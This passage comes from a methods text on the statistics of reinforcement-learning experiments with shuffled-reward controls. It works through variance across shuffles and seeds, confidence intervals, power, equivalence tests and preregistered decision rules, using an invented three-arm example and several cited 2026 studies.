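$$Y_{jk} = \mu + s_j + e_{jk},$$

where s_j is the effect of the shuffle, with variance σ_s², and e_jk is everything else that varies between runs, with variance σ_e². With J shuffles and K seeds for each, the average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{JK} .$$

Suppose σ_s is 3 points, σ_e is 2, and there is enough compute for ten control runs. Ten seeds on one shuffle give a standard error of 3.1 points, although an estimate based only on the spread of those ten runs would be 0.6. Five shuffles with two seeds each give 1.5, and ten shuffles with one seed each give 1.1. Using a new shuffle for every run is therefore the best way to estimate the average.

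To separate the two sources, however, at least some shuffles need two or more seeds. The variance among seeds that share a shuffle estimates σ_e². The variance among the shuffle averages estimates σ_s² + σ_e²/K, so subtracting σ_e²/K leaves σ_s². With five shuffles this estimate is rough and can be negative, in which case the experimenter should treat it as zero. The comparison between arms counts each shuffle's average as one observation. With redrawn shuffles, runs don't need to be grouped by shuffle, provided each run draws its own sequence of permutations.

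### A worked analysis of three arms

The numbers in this example are invented. An evolutionary search looks for caterpillars in simulated worlds, with five runs per arm. In the no-signal arm, every candidate has the same number of offspring. The shuffled arm redraws its permutation at every generation. People who don't know which arm a picture came from judge which of 100 final pictures from each run show a caterpillar.

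| Arm | Caterpillars per 100 pictures, by run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 9, 10, 12, 14, 15 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled | 10, 13, 15, 17, 20 | 15 | 3.8 |
| True | 25, 26, 28, 31, 35 | 29 | 4.1 |

The presence effect is 15 − 12 = 3 and the structure effect is 29 − 15 = 14. For two arms A and B with n runs each and standard deviations s_A and s_B, the standard error of the difference and its interval are

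$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{n}}, \qquad \text{difference} \pm t \cdot \mathrm{SE} .$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. Welch's formula, which allows for unequal variances, gives about seven degrees of freedom for the presence effect and eight for the structure effect, so t is 2.37 and 2.31 respectively.

| Effect | Estimate | 95% interval | Exact two-sided p |
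|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 3 | −1.8 to 7.8 | 0.21 |
| Structure | 14 | 8.3 to 19.7 | 0.008 |
| Overall gain | 17 | 11.9 to 22.1 | 0.008 |

The content of the reward clearly mattered. The presence effect might be anywhere from slightly negative to as large as 7.8 caterpillars. Krishnamachari advises reporting the size of an effect and its interval first and the p-value last. That suits this case well, because readers couldn't tell from "p = 0.21" alone how wide the range is.

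Both effects are calculated from the shuffled arm, so their errors are linked. If the five shuffled runs averaged two caterpillars too high by chance, the presence effect would be two too large and the structure effect two too small. Extra runs are therefore most useful in the shuffled arm. If runs vary equally within each arm, the best allocation gives the shuffled arm about 1.4 times as many runs as each of the others.

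Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, gives a formula for the number of runs per arm that detects a real difference Δ 80% of the time:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} .$$

With a standard deviation σ of 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per arm, a 3-point difference about 44, and a 2-point difference nearly 100. Verma stresses that σ must measure variation between independent runs, not between checkpoints of one run. In the caterpillar example, detecting a presence effect of 3 would take just under 20 runs per arm.

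An estimate of σ from a few runs may be badly wrong. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the full 20 varied much more.

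### When no difference appears

A p-value of 0.21 does not show that the presence effect is zero, and a non-significant structure effect does not show that the content of the reward was irrelevant. Supporting either claim requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the experimenter chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The experimenter then tests two hypotheses, that the difference is δ or more and that it is −δ or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level is equivalent to finding that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

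Suppose the experimenter had fixed a margin of 5 caterpillars in advance. The 90% interval for the presence effect runs from −0.9 to 6.9, which includes zero and extends past 5, so the experiment establishes neither a difference nor equality within the margin. If the real presence effect were zero, about nine runs per arm would give an 80% chance of establishing equality within the margin.

Knopov and Shvai began with a case of this kind, a study with two runs per method. It found two training methods within 0.006 of each other on a score between 0 and 1, but could not show that they were equal within a margin of 0.01 (p = 0.33). Knopov and Shvai calculate that the design had roughly a 3% chance of showing this, so the failure is almost no evidence about whether the methods differ. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each.

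A margin chosen after seeing the interval, so that it contains the interval, does not establish equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins of this kind but correctly treats them as exclusion bounds. In the caterpillar example, the experimenter could say that the data rule out a presence effect of 7 or more in either direction, but would have to judge separately whether a smaller effect would matter.

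### When a few runs carry the mean

The same average can result from similar changes in every run or from large changes in only a few. Among 16 OLMo-2 runs with random rewards, a single run supplied most of the mean gain. Intervals based on the mean are unreliable in such cases. The bootstrap, a common alternative, resamples the runs with replacement and recalculates the mean each time. But 36% of resamples of 16 runs leave out the exceptional run, while others include it two or three times. Krishnamachari advises against simple bootstrap intervals with fewer than about eight runs, because they tend to be too narrow.

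*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. It indicates what a typical run will do better than the mean does. In a shuffled-reward control, though, it can discard the most interesting result, that uninformative rewards occasionally produce a large gain. It is better to plot every run and report the mean, the interquartile mean and the number of runs that passed a threshold chosen in advance. That number needs an interval too, because one success in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 30%.

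If the true reward produces large gains in most runs and the shuffled reward does so in only a few, the structure effect is mainly a difference in how often training succeeds, and success rates describe it better than means. Reporting only the best run from each arm would hide this difference and favour whichever arm had more runs.

### Deciding what counts before the runs

With very few runs, the strength of the evidence depends on what the experimenter predicted. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compares three rewards for training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with the same three seeds for each. The first reward required an exact match with the correct answer. The second gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third did this but also gave a small minimum reward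 to well-formed wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on test questions at the best checkpoint within the first 180 updates.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit with a minimum | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Partial credit | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Exact match only | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |

The exact-match reward came last with every seed. If the reward made no difference, a particular reward would have a one in three chance of coming last with each seed, and a 1/27 chance (0.037) of coming last with all three. That p-value assumes that the researchers had predicted which reward would come last. They had singled out the exact-match reward for testing, but had not registered whether they expected it to do better or worse, and an earlier pilot had suggested that a different reward would come last. Jayadas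 and colleagues therefore also give two larger values, which fit the history of the experiment better: 2/27 (0.074) for a two-sided test, and 3/27 (0.111) for the chance that the same reward, whichever it was, would come last with every seed.

The 1/27 probability assumes that all three rewards are equivalent, so the result is evidence only against that assumption. If the exact-match reward were as good as one rival and the other rival were better, it would still have a 1/8 chance of coming last with all three seeds. The same applies to an experiment with no-signal, shuffled and true arms. If the true arm comes first with all three seeds, the ranking test gives 1/27, but comparing it with the shuffled arm alone gives only 1/8.

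The three seeds make the exact-match reward look like a poor choice for this model, but they don't establish how much worse it is. The plain partial-credit reward beat it by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points across the seeds, an average of 3.3 with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 11.1. When Jayadas and colleagues let the runs with seeds 43 and 44 continue beyond 180 updates, the exact-match reward came last with only two of the three seeds. They also chose each checkpoint by its score on the same test questions, which could have favoured some rewards more than others.

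Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, shows how a decision rule written in advance can correct a mistaken conclusion. The agent in this study influences a hidden machine with a few states. At each step, either the agent or chance supplies a symbol, which changes the state. In one task, the agent earns a reward if the final number of ones is even, and in another, if the symbols form a binary number divisible by three. The agent sees the symbols but not the state. Allchin trained a probe to read the state from the agent's network and measured how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common state.

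With A2C, a fairly weak policy-gradient method, the probe did no better than chance. This suggested that an agent cannot learn the state from a single reward at the end of an episode. Before trying a stronger optimiser, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations, an experimental design and a rule for choosing between the explanations. If the optimiser was the problem, switching to PPO would raise the probe's score, and if the reward signal was the problem, changing how the final reward is credited to earlier steps would raise it. The table gives the excess accuracy averaged over five seeds, with 95% intervals.

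| Optimiser and credit for earlier steps | Even number of ones | Divisible by three |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, equal credit | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, less credit for earlier steps | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, less credit for earlier steps | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |

Allchin concluded that the optimiser mattered more and withdrew the first reading. The withdrawal was justified, because one clear success, such as PPO with equal credit on divisibility by three, refutes the claim that such rewards cannot teach the state. The conclusion that the optimiser mattered more is less certain. On that task, giving earlier steps less credit raised the score by 0.13 with A2C and lowered it by 0.13 with PPO, so the effect of each factor depends on the other. The rule also required a "substantial" rise without a numerical threshold.

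Both arms of this experiment used the true reward, but the result matters for shuffled controls. On the task with an even number of ones, A2C earned no more than random play. Training on a shuffled reward could hardly have done much worse, so an experimenter using only A2C would have found a structure effect near zero and might have wrongly attributed that to the reward. More training might not have exposed the mistake. With five times the budget, A2C learned the state in the divisibility task, where the probe's excess accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.34, but excess accuracy stayed at 0.02 in the even-ones task.
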